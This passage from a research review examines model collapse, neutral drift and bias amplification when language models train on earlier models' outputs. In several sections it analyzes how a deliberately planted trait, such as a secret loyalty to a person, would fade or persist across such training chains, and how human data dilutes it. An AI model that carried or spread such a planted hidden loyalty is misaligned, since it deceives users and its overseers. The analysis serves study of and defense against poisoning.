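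| Measure | At the start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random 70% | Generation 10, best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Discarding passages at random, which shrinks the batch without favoring any kind of passage, made almost no difference. The quality filter slowed the spread of regular forms and kept systematicity above its starting level. Guo and colleagues got nearly the same systematicity with an evaluator from a different model family, so the benefit didn't depend on using LLaMA to evaluate LLaMA's output.

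The spread of regular verbs looks like a pull towards a prior that favors simple patterns. Rare items disappeared first, as expected from such a pull, although finite batches also lose rare items by chance. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Reducing the batch to 5,000 passages per generation sped up the changes, as the theory predicts, and systematicity peaked in the first or second generation instead of the third.

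The theorem's most distinctive prediction is that the starting point stops mattering. Guo and colleagues tested this with a second starting corpus generated from a perfectly regular grammar. Over ten unfiltered generations, systematicity fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in that chain and from 0.41 to 0.31 in the ordinary one. This is good evidence that the chains converge on the same value, at least for this property. The models had probably not reached that value yet, since Guo and colleagues' estimates of when the chain would settle range from about 17 to 30 generations.

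In the ordinary chain, however, systematicity rose to 0.47 by generation three before it fell. A single trait in a two-hypothesis chain can't rise and then fall like this, and Guo and colleagues note that the steady amplification described by Ren and colleagues doesn't predict it either. They attribute the rise to compression, in which learners reorganize language into simpler patterns before they begin to lose its distinctions. They argue that the models weren't merely cleaning up messy text, because systematicity also rose in the regular corpus, but it rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 there, which is weak support.

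Guo and colleagues had the models write their passages with settings that favor common forms before any learning takes place. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, to 0.8, and excluded the least likely words. Regular forms still rose to 0.81 at a temperature of 1, so the settings probably sped up the trend without causing all of it.

### How closely trained networks follow the theory

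The theory's predictions depend on whether a language model samples or maximizes, and the evidence is mixed. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can count as a form of maximizing. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, treated GPT-4 as a sampler. In one task, they asked it to predict the lifespan of a man of a given age, drew a new age at random from the years up to that prediction, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of several quantities and took the final answers as GPT-4's prior.

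If that prior is real, it should help to predict GPT-4's answers in other tests. Zhu and Griffiths checked this for judgments about causes. The recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's separate judgments at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one, while a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely reached 0.85 and 0.72. The recovered prior's average error was slightly lower in one case and slightly higher in the other. This is modest support from a model with fixed weights. For training, Zhu and Griffiths warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Guo and colleagues describe their link to the theory as a structural correspondence, because nobody has established when fine-tuning approximates Bayesian sampling.

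Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and had BERT, an early language model, fill it in. After many rounds, the sentences reflected BERT's prior more than the original wording. The frequency ranks of words in 5,000 such sentences correlated at 0.75 with those in BERT's training text, though the sentences had somewhat more nouns and fewer verbs and prepositions. So the prior of an original model is roughly the text it learned from, with a tilt towards simpler constructions.

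The theory fits worst on the speed of forgetting. An ideal learner with five clear observations per generation hardly forgets, and a fine-tuning set may hold thousands. A trait that all those examples displayed clearly should survive almost unchanged for longer than any experiment has run. If such a trait fades quickly, the network must be learning much less from its data than an ideal learner would. Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes over the data, which leaves much of the original model's behavior in place. But if the examples barely reveal the trait, the theory does predict quick fading.

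The worked example also assumes that a learner either has a trait or lacks it, while a language model can show a trait in half of its answers. A learner whose hypotheses were rates could copy that rate quite faithfully. Its prior would be a preference among rates, and a maximizer's rate would not have to jump to zero or 100 percent.

### Foreign traits, familiar traits and moving priors

Even with these reservations, the theory usefully predicts that a planted trait foreign to the original model should fade in restarted chains, because every generation starts again from a model that leans against it. A secret loyalty to a particular person is an extreme example of such a trait. How long it lasts depends on how clearly the synthetic data express it. A loyalty that shows only in rare situations would leave few signs in an ordinary dataset, so the chain should lose it quickly unless something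 else transmits it.

A planted trait that agrees with the prior can grow. If someone plants a weak form of a habit that the original model tends towards, such as giving long answers, the habit would rise to the original model's level in a chain of samplers and stop there. It would need another cause to grow further, such as maximizing, selection or a change in the prior. The original model's rate is therefore the natural baseline for judging whether a planted trait has faded or grown.

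Continued chains have no such fixed baseline, because each generation's training changes the prior of the next. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence of this. It reports that fine-tuning models on an opinion shifted their built-in bias towards that opinion in later discussions, though the experiment covers only one round of training.

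If each learner in the worked example starts from its predecessor's posterior instead of the shared prior, and produces data according to that belief, the trait on average neither fades nor grows over many rounds. When the current belief in the trait is 0.9, the next observation has a 0.86 probability of showing the trait, which would raise the belief to 0.994. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.32. The probability-weighted average of these outcomes is exactly 0.9, so nothing pulls the trait back to the original model's level. The belief in each chain still drifts until it is close to 0 or 1. Starting from 0.9, nine chains in ten would end with the trait fixed and one in ten would lose it.

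Real training can push models towards or away from the original model, and Roe and colleagues' DPO loop pushes them away. Even without such a push, continued training removes the pull that makes a foreign trait fade.

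## Model collapse and the chance loss of rare content

A trait can disappear by chance, even when no prior disfavors it, because a finite batch of training text may not include it. This kind of loss is central to the debate over model collapse, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought to wide attention. The paper describes early collapse, in which a lineage loses the rare content in the tails of the original distribution, and late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less.

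They trace collapse to three kinds of error. They consider sampling error the main cause, and it arises because every dataset is finite. Expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as the biases of gradient descent, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Sampling error moves a trait's frequency up or down at random, while a bias in the learning procedure can push it the same way in every generation.

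### The shrinking bell curve

The best-known proof concerns a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve and uses their mean and variance to define the next one. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit.

The variance usually shrinks even though its estimate is unbiased, meaning that the new variance equals the old one on average. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and repeated multiplication by factors that average 1 usually shrinks a number. For example, a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average over many chains stays constant only because a few chains reach very large variances. With 100 numbers per generation, the typical variance falls by about 1 percent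 each time and halves in about 68 generations. With 10,000 numbers, halving takes about 6,900 generations.

The mean also moves a little at random in each generation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this movement, not the vanishing tails, makes the expected distance grow without limit. So for a trait that varies by degree, such as answer length, a lineage could become more and more uniform around a level that nobody chose. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) strengthened earlier results on bell curves and linear regression by proving that they hold for almost every individual chain. Collapse occurs in these models unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers keep the old data.

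### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the articles, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on what it wrote.

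In one condition, later models trained on none of the original articles, and performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In the other, each generation's training data included a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance degraded only slightly. By the ninth generation, one affected model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

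The comparison between the two conditions is confounded because the models trained for five passes over the data in one and ten in the other. The prompts also introduced human text into both conditions. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the synthetic text favored common wording from the start.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran a better-controlled version. OPT-125m generated text without prompts by sampling from its own probabilities, and every generation restarted from the original weights. Over ten generations, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 with no human data. It leveled off at 68 when people had written 10 percent of each training set, at 56 with 30 percent, and at 52 with 50 percent, so even the smallest human share prevented more than half of the increase.

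### A planted trait under neutral drift

Population geneticists use the term neutral drift for random changes in the frequency of a gene that is neither helpful nor harmful. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applied the same mathematics to text. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's documents show a planted trait. The next generation learns from M documents sampled independently, and then shows the trait exactly as often as they did. The new fraction has these properties:

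- its expected value is p, so on average the trait neither grows nor fades;
- its variance is p(1 − p)/M;
- the chance that no document in the sample shows the trait is (1 − p)^M.

A trait that reaches 0 percent can return only if something outside the chain supplies it, and a trait that reaches 100 percent can't decline. Every chain eventually ends in one of these states. Let q be the probability of ending at 100 percent. The expected final frequency is q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q. Since the expected frequency never changes, q must equal the starting frequency, p. The table gives the results for 1,000 documents per generation.

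| Trait's starting frequency | Missing from the next sample | Gone within ten generations | Eventually takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | about 84% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.004% | about 18% | 1% |
| 10% | practically never | practically never | 10% |

Someone who examines only the lineages where a rare trait survives could wrongly conclude that copying favors it. Suppose the trait starts at 0.1 percent, copying neither favors nor disfavors it, and only 16 percent of lineages still have it after ten generations. For the average across all lineages to stay at 0.1 percent, the average in the surviving 16 percent must be about 0.6 percent, six times the starting frequency.

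Common traits drift very little over a few generations. A trait in half of the documents would typically stay within about 5 percentage points of its starting level after ten generations. With 1,000 documents, a fall like that of the owl preference, from 56 to 21 percent in nine generations, would be more than seven standard deviations from what drift predicts, so a decay of that size needs a systematic cause.

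Complete takeover by one outcome is also extremely slow with realistic amounts of data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected time until it happens is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy, or variety, of the original distribution. Taking this simple model at face value for the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

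### How closely trained models follow drift

Le tested the drift formula on trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The models learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks per generation. After 12 generations without fresh human text, only about a fifth of the original rare words remained in the training data. The formula predicted the share of surviving rare words to within 3 percentage points throughout, with no parameters fitted to the results. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) reports similar success in predicting when a small model retrained on its own predictions first loses a rare event.

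Pretrained language models can lose rare words more slowly than drift predicts. In Le's OPT-125m chains without human data, 59 percent of the rare words survived ten generations, while drift predicted 33 percent. Le attributes this to restarting every generation from the original weights, which could still supply those words. A planted trait absent from the original weights would not be restored this way.

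Gilestro measured deviations from neutral drift in both directions. Two small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed collapse. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. It started with 30 kinds of handwritten digit and drew only one after 15 generations, but adding about 10 percent real digits in each generation preserved all 30. Gilestro therefore describes a trained network's behavior as neutral drift plus a measurable bias. For a planted trait of ordinary strength, the bias probably matters much more than the drift.

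### Low temperature and repeated noise

The temperature setting is a common source of bias. At temperature T, a model raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a trait depends on one choice between two options, and the model would otherwise show it 10 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.8 lowers that to 6 percent. If each generation copies the lowered rate and applies the same setting again, the trait falls to 0.12 percent after five generations. But a trait that starts at 60 percent rises to 77 percent over the same five generations, because temperatures below 1 favor the more common option.

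Real models apply the temperature to every token, so the effect on a trait depends on how many wordings can express it. But the general direction is well supported. In the language-model experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Selecting probable text has a similar effect. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 percent of rare words survived, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half.

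Random noise can become a consistent bias if software repeats it. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found this problem in chains that used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every candidate, divides the candidate's probability by its number and picks the largest result. If a developer sets one seed (the starting value for the random numbers) for a whole batch, every response in the batch gets the same numbers. Tokens that drew small numbers then tend to win at the same positions in unrelated responses. Training makes those tokens more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, they draw the same small numbers and win by a larger margin.

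In each generation, Liu and Han had StableLM-2-1.6B continue 4,200 Wikipedia passages, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of its responses. When all responses in every generation used the same random seed, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98 to 15 percent in three generations. Changing the shared seed each generation kept it at about 95 percent, and giving each response its own seed kept it above 99 percent, even when those seeds were reused in every generation. In four chains that reused a shared seed, a single phrase ended up in 99 to 100 percent of responses. Neutral drift would be very unlikely to make a rare phrase universal in three generations.

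The model also learned the phrase. When Liu and Han gave each response its own seed in the third generation, 46 percent of responses still opened with it. The evidence comes from models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and mostly from one chain per condition, and the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Still, it is a reason for caution about experiments that report rapid collapse or amplification. Liu and Han found the same seed pattern in the code of a 2025 paper by Kazdan and colleagues. In the data released for one round of that experiment, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not test whether this affected the paper's conclusions.

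### Why keeping earlier data changes the result

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* explains the effect of accumulation with linear regression. The first model estimates how d input features determine an output from T examples that contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model learns from outputs that its predecessor generated, with new noise added. The error of the first fit is:

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

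Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error to what it inherits, so the total after n generations is n · E₁. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise moves the estimate only 1/i as far, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large. The total is:

E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times E₁ under replacement and 1.55 times E₁ under accumulation. If each generation trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated pool, but generated entirely by the latest model, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

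Experiments with language models gave the same result. Models with 9 to 125 million parameters were trained from scratch in every generation, starting with TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that stood in for human text. Test error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. For image generators, adding the output to the earlier data slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from generated faces.

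Accumulation also protects a planted trait even when the pool contains human text. Suppose the pool starts with equal batches of human text without the trait and text from the planted model, in which a fraction x of documents show it. The trait's frequency in the pool is then x/2. A model that copies this frequency adds another batch at x/2, so the pool stays at x/2. The same happens in every later generation, so the original human text dilutes the trait only once.

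New human text dilutes the trait, but slowly if developers keep the old data. If people add as much text as the newest model does in every round, the trait's frequency in the pool falls to 35 percent of its initial level after nine more rounds. If developers instead discard the old data and train only on each round's new text, half of it human and half model-written, the frequency falls to 0.2 percent of that level. These calculations assume faithful copying and no selection. Keeping old data, the practice that best prevents model collapse, can therefore be the worse choice for removing a trait.

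### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some refer to rising error on real data, others to a distorted distribution, such as one that loses rare content or gains invented content, and one to a change in how much a model gains from additional data. Researchers can therefore agree on a result and still disagree about whether it is collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers called this collapse because any increase in error met their definition. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which Schaeffer coauthored, treats the same result as evidence against collapse because the error stopped growing.

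Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that leading models' error will not rise catastrophically, because real data remain available and datasets are getting larger and better. They expect some rare content to disappear but don't know how much or how fast. Their case against the replacement scenario is convincing for pretraining on web text, which they set out to assess. It is weaker for fine-tuning, where a developer can easily train a model only on the newest teacher's answers. They acknowledge that settings other than pretraining may matter.

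The definition also affects what an experiment can show about accumulation. In Le's trigram chains, a pool that kept all earlier data retained 100 percent of its rare words, which was almost guaranteed because the original text stayed in the pool. The models' perplexity on human text still grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, describe a loss that a simple count would miss. After six rounds of training an image generator partly on its own output, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their reference share. Similarly, a keyword count for a planted trait could miss a weakening preference if the word associated with it survived.

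Synthetic data does not always cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that collapse depends on contamination from unstable sources. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher learns only from stable sources. But a stable source can still have a planted trait, such as a loyalty, and a teacher that never changes could pass that trait on to every student.

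### Preserving variety and removing a trait

Human text can preserve a lineage's variety without doing much to remove a trait. Gilestro measures variety as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. In this model, if m human samples enter each generation and make up a small part of the data, variety eventually settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in human text. One human sample per generation preserves about two thirds of that variety and ten preserve about 95 percent, however much synthetic data accompanies them.

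Dilution depends on the share of training documents that are human. If ten documents in a training set of 1,000 are human and lack the trait, the trait's expected frequency falls by 1 percent per generation and halves in 69 generations. In a set of a million documents, the same ten would have almost no effect on the trait, although they would still preserve 95 percent of the variety in the long run. If the trait sometimes occurs in human text, new human data can bring it back after drift has removed it.

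The topic of the human text also matters. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and found that a fixed amount of real data preserved about half of one topic's rare items when all the data covered that topic, but only 7 percent when the data was spread evenly across the ten. Diluting a planted trait with human text probably has a similar limit. For example, human text about cooking would do little to weaken a loyalty that appears only when users ask about a certain politician.

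Correct information does not remove old content at once, either. Le trained OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived and moved 40 percent of them to another city between generations. Human text, which always gave the current city, made up 30 percent of the data. In later generations, models in restarted chains gave an outdated city for 8 percent of the people and those in continued chains for 21 percent, compared with at most 3 percent for models trained only on current human text. These outdated answers resemble a planted trait that human text openly contradicts, although nobody planted them.

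## Social bias in loops that add fresh human data

Many real model lineages keep receiving new human text, because people go on writing while developers retrain their models. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) work out how far a model's bias can grow under those conditions. They define bias amplification as the difference between how often a model gives a certain kind of answer and how often people give it in the original data. Their main example is a program that tags photos. Some users accept its tags and post the photos online, others write their own tags, and the developer trains the next version on both.

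### Nurses, doctors and the likeliest answer

Suppose the photos show female health workers. People have tagged two thirds of them as nurses and one third as doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model is most accurate if it tags every new photo as a nurse, which is right two times out of three. But if half of the next round's photos have that model's tags, the share tagged as nurses rises from 67 to 83 percent. A model that samples, tagging a random two thirds as nurses, is right only five times in nine, but it leaves the proportions unchanged.

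Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the models it produces are about as biased as their training data. Its calibration error δ satisfies this condition:

| bias of the training data − average bias of the resulting models' answers | ≤ δ

The condition must hold for every possible way of labeling the same inputs. With the tags above, sampling has an error of zero, while always choosing the likeliest tag has an error of 33 percentage points. If people had split their tags almost evenly, that error would be close to 50 points.

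This is why sampling is more stable. If a model has learned the answer probabilities to within δ, its sampled answers will also match the training data to within δ. Always choosing the most likely answer gives no such guarantee, because it makes an answer with even a slight majority the only answer, as maximizers do in chains of Bayesian learners.

### The limit on total amplification

In each round, people add m new examples and the latest model adds k, and developers keep all the old data. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias then never differs from the human level by more than:

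(m + k)/m · δ

This follows from a short calculation. Let e be the excess bias of the accumulated data over purely human data. A model trained on the accumulated data has an excess of at most e + δ. New human examples have no excess, so a new batch averages an excess of at most k(e + δ)/(m + k). The accumulated data stop changing when this equals e, which gives e = (k/m)·δ. The next model can add another δ, for a total of (m + k)/m · δ.

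The multiplier is 1 divided by the human share of the new data, so total amplification is at most 2δ with a human share of 50 percent, 10δ with 10 percent, and 100δ with 1 percent. The linear illustration gives the same ceiling if copying is exact and every generation adds a constant δ.

Keeping old data delays the growth of the bias. In the worst case, every model adds the full δ in the same direction. With a human share of 10 percent, the bias then gets halfway from δ to 10δ only once the pool has grown about a thousandfold. If developers train only on each round's new data, the bias reaches that level within seven rounds.

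### Dogs, cooks and toxic sentences

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three restarted chains that accumulated data. In the first, they used small images, half of them dogs, and tracked how often the model answered "dog". Over 90 rounds the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The share of dog answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80 percent of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half.

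This stability is surprising because the classifier always gave its top answer. To explain it, Taori and Hashimoto draw on distributional generalization, the conjecture that networks which fit their training examples almost perfectly tend to behave like samplers. When such a network can't tell two kinds of image apart, its answers reproduce the mix of labels it has memorized. The growing training set also limited the bias by reducing δ. When Taori and Hashimoto kept the set at its original size, the bias grew more and came closer to the bound.

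The second experiment was much less stable. Its models named the activity in a photo and the people and objects involved. For activities in which 60 to 80 percent of the people were women, the human labels said "female" about 70 percent of the time, but the first model did so 90 percent of the time. An initial error of 20 points makes the bound useless, since even with equal human and model data it allows a rate of 110 percent. After 16 rounds, the rate was 97 percent when 80 percent of the labels came from models and 95 percent when half did. In activities with a male majority, the models moved the other way, and "female" fell below 10 percent. Most of the distortion came from the first round of training, before any feedback, and the loop added 5 to 7 points to the initial 20.

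The third experiment most closely resembles language-model lineages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences from a dataset that contains many toxic sentences, and its completions made up 80 percent of each round's new data. Taori and Hashimoto compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random, weighted by probability, from the most probable words that together cover 90 percent of the probability.

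| Measure | Human text | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, nucleus sampling | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | – | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Toxicity never grew, because the models started out less toxic than the human text and amplifying that difference meant becoming even less toxic. The overuse of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, more than doubled under beam search and exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated the error δ from the first model alone, which can understate it, and nobody had shown that distributional generalization applies to language models.

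They then trained GPT-2 for five times as many passes to try to make it behave more like a sampler. This cut the final number of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data. Few developers would accept these drawbacks when sampling is nearly as stable.

### Assumptions behind the bound

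The proof assumes that the inputs never change. This is reasonable for photos, since a tagging program hardly affects what people photograph, but less so for assistants, whose answers influence what users ask next.

A more serious assumption is that new human data have the same bias as the original human data. If people pick up a model's habits, or post its text as their own, the human examples correct the model less. Suppose half of each new batch looks human, but a quarter of that half is model output. The true human share is then 37.5 percent, and the ceiling rises from 2δ to about 2.7δ. The bound also doesn't account for people choosing which outputs to post.

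A model's choices can become more concentrated even when its average bias stays within Taori and Hashimoto's ceiling, because concentration measures how much a few options dominate, whichever options they are. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyzes a system that retrains on a mix of fresh user choices and choices from the previously deployed model, and concludes that the choices still become more concentrated over repeated rounds.

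### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked political bias through a continued chain. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued those articles in 64-token blocks, as in Shumailov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, but always chose the most likely next token. Its output became the next generation's training set. A separate classifier labeled the output's political leaning.

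Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labeled 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and only about 5 percent as left-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent. That share peaked at 67.6 percent in generation six and then leveled off. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues found a rightward shift with beam search and nucleus sampling too, so choosing the most likely token can't be the whole cause.

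Part of the shift could come from how it was measured. The classifier performed well on human articles, but by generation ten the model's text was largely incoherent, and nobody knows how reliable the classifier is on such text. Wang and colleagues also compared versions of one article by hand. The first fine-tuned model changed "undocumented immigrant" to "illegal immigrants", and by generation four the text praised Donald Trump's character instead of discussing his political dilemma. This supports the classifier's results for generations when the text was still readable, but only for one article.

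Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. Training for five times as many passes slowed the shift at first but failed later, and it made the text worse. The other two remedies lowered the right-leaning share from 53.7 percent at the start of the chain. By generation ten, it was 41.9 percent when a random 10 percent of the human articles was added to each round, and 42.7 percent when all earlier data was accumulated. Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives only an upper bound on bias, and actual bias can be far below it. Here the bound ruled out almost no result, because the first fine-tuned model's right-leaning share was already 20 points above the one-third found in human articles, and human articles made up only 10 percent of the data.

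Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes. Part of their evidence is a simulation with 100,000 numbers per generation, enough to make sampling error negligible. Each model gave more weight to numbers that had a high probability under the previous model, and the distribution narrowed around a biased value. Without the weighting, the distribution stayed the same. This shows that amplification doesn't require sampling error. But the weighting effectively squares the model's probabilities in every generation, as a temperature of 0.5 would, so the simulation assumes the mechanism that produces the bias.

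Wang and colleagues also examined 9,216 neurons, the small computing units of the network, across 66 versions of GPT-2. Changes in the weights of 3,243 neurons correlated with changes in political bias, and changes in the weights of 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, which they take as evidence of separate mechanisms. Two random groups of those sizes would share about 364, so the overlap is roughly what chance would produce. That is consistent with unrelated processes, but correlations can't establish that either group of neurons caused the changes in bias or quality.

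The last experiment by Wang and colleagues used only centrist human articles, so a perfect copy of the human data would have been 100 percent centrist. Over ten generations, with 10 percent human articles in each round, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent, and the text stayed coherent. The rise brought the output closer to the human data, and the fresh human articles probably contributed to it. Wang and colleagues instead present it as bias growing without collapse.

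### Biographies of men and women

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a better-controlled test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on biographies the model generated. In the seeded condition, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In the few-shot condition, the prompt contained three human-written biographies from one profession, and the model generated a new one.

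To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's true profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between its accuracy on men's and women's biographies, combined over all professions with a formula that gives large differences extra weight. They also tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. After the first training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and the MMLU score was 42.1 percent. The table shows the later results.

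| Further training data | Chain | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 4 rounds | MMLU after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same human biographies | Continued | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Seeded | Restarted | 17.5 | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| Few-shot | Restarted | 16.4 | 19.7 | 39.4% |
| Seeded | Continued | 15.8 | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Few-shot | Continued | 16.4 | 13.9 | 26.9% |

The gap widened in the first round of synthetic training, before general ability had fallen much. In the restarted seeded chain, it grew by more than four points while the MMLU score didn't change. The measurements are noisy, and one gap went from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in successive rounds. But all 20 gaps measured after synthetic training were larger than any of the five measured after human training, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

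In the human-text control, four more rounds on human biographies lowered MMLU scores almost as much as four rounds on seeded text did, so synthetic data were not the main cause of the falling scores in the seeded continued chain. Repeated training on such a narrow kind of text seems to damage general ability whether people or models wrote it, but the gap widened only with synthetic text.

The bias mostly followed existing associations. In the seeded continued chain, the model's advantage on female nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in five rounds, and its advantage on male attorneys grew from 21 to 49. This happened even though about 48 percent of the text in that condition was human. The human text may have offered little protection because it was the opening of each biography, which often reveals the person's gender and could have prompted the model to add stereotyped details in its own half.

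Restarting did not reliably help. The few-shot continued chain ended with a smaller gap than the restarted one, but its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80 to 72 percent by the fifth round, and its MMLU score was 24.6 percent, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The gap may have been smaller simply because the model made more mistakes about both men and women.

### An equilibrium level of bias?

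Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) report in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that gender bias can grow or shrink, which is easier to reconcile with the pull towards a prior than a bias that always grew. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, 50 instructions, such as describing a nurse's responsibilities, and had it write five new instructions from each. They repeated this with the new instructions, and had 6,250 after three generations. They never retrained the model, so the experiment tests repeated prompting, not training on earlier outputs.

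Kattamuri and colleagues started three chains at different levels of gender bias. On a measure based on the similarity of meanings, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the lowest chain and fell from 0.180 to 0.134 and from 0.273 to 0.203 in the other two. They conclude that the model has a natural level of about 0.11 to 0.13. The directions of change fit this idea, but the highest chain was still far above that range when the experiment stopped. The equilibrium level, if there is one, also depends on the measure. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 and from 0.467 to 0.579 in the first two chains and barely changed in the third.

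The study also compared ways to reduce the bias. Pairing each gendered instruction with a gender-swapped version lowered the average difference between a classifier's predicted probabilities for men and women by 91 percent. This reduction is not very surprising, because a classifier trained on balanced examples tends to predict both genders equally often. Removing strongly stereotyped instructions reduced the difference in one chain, doubled it in another and had no effect in the third. The differences between the methods on the meaning-based measure were not statistically significant.

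### Inherited biases and planted traits

Fresh human data pull a model towards the human level of a trait, and for social biases that level may be high. The original model learned these biases from human text, and new human text often contains them too. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, the first training on human biographies widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2 points. In Taori and Hashimoto's third experiment, people wrote toxic completions more often than the model did, so a larger human share would probably have made the model more toxic.

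Fresh human data doesn't replenish a planted trait that people never express. Taori and Hashimoto's bound uses a constant error δ, which is too pessimistic for such a trait because copying errors should shrink as the trait fades. Suppose people write 20 percent of each round's data and developers discard the old data. An inherited bias with a δ of 5 points could settle as much as 25 points above the human level. A planted trait that models copy faithfully would lose a fifth of its strength each round and have 11 percent left after ten rounds.

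*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) examined a bias that comes from models rather than people. Two Llama models, used as judges of summaries, strongly preferred their own output. Fine-tuning reduced this preference whatever the source of the data, and human data reduced it most. This is some evidence that human text weakens a tendency it lacks, though nobody planted the preference and the test covered only one round of training.

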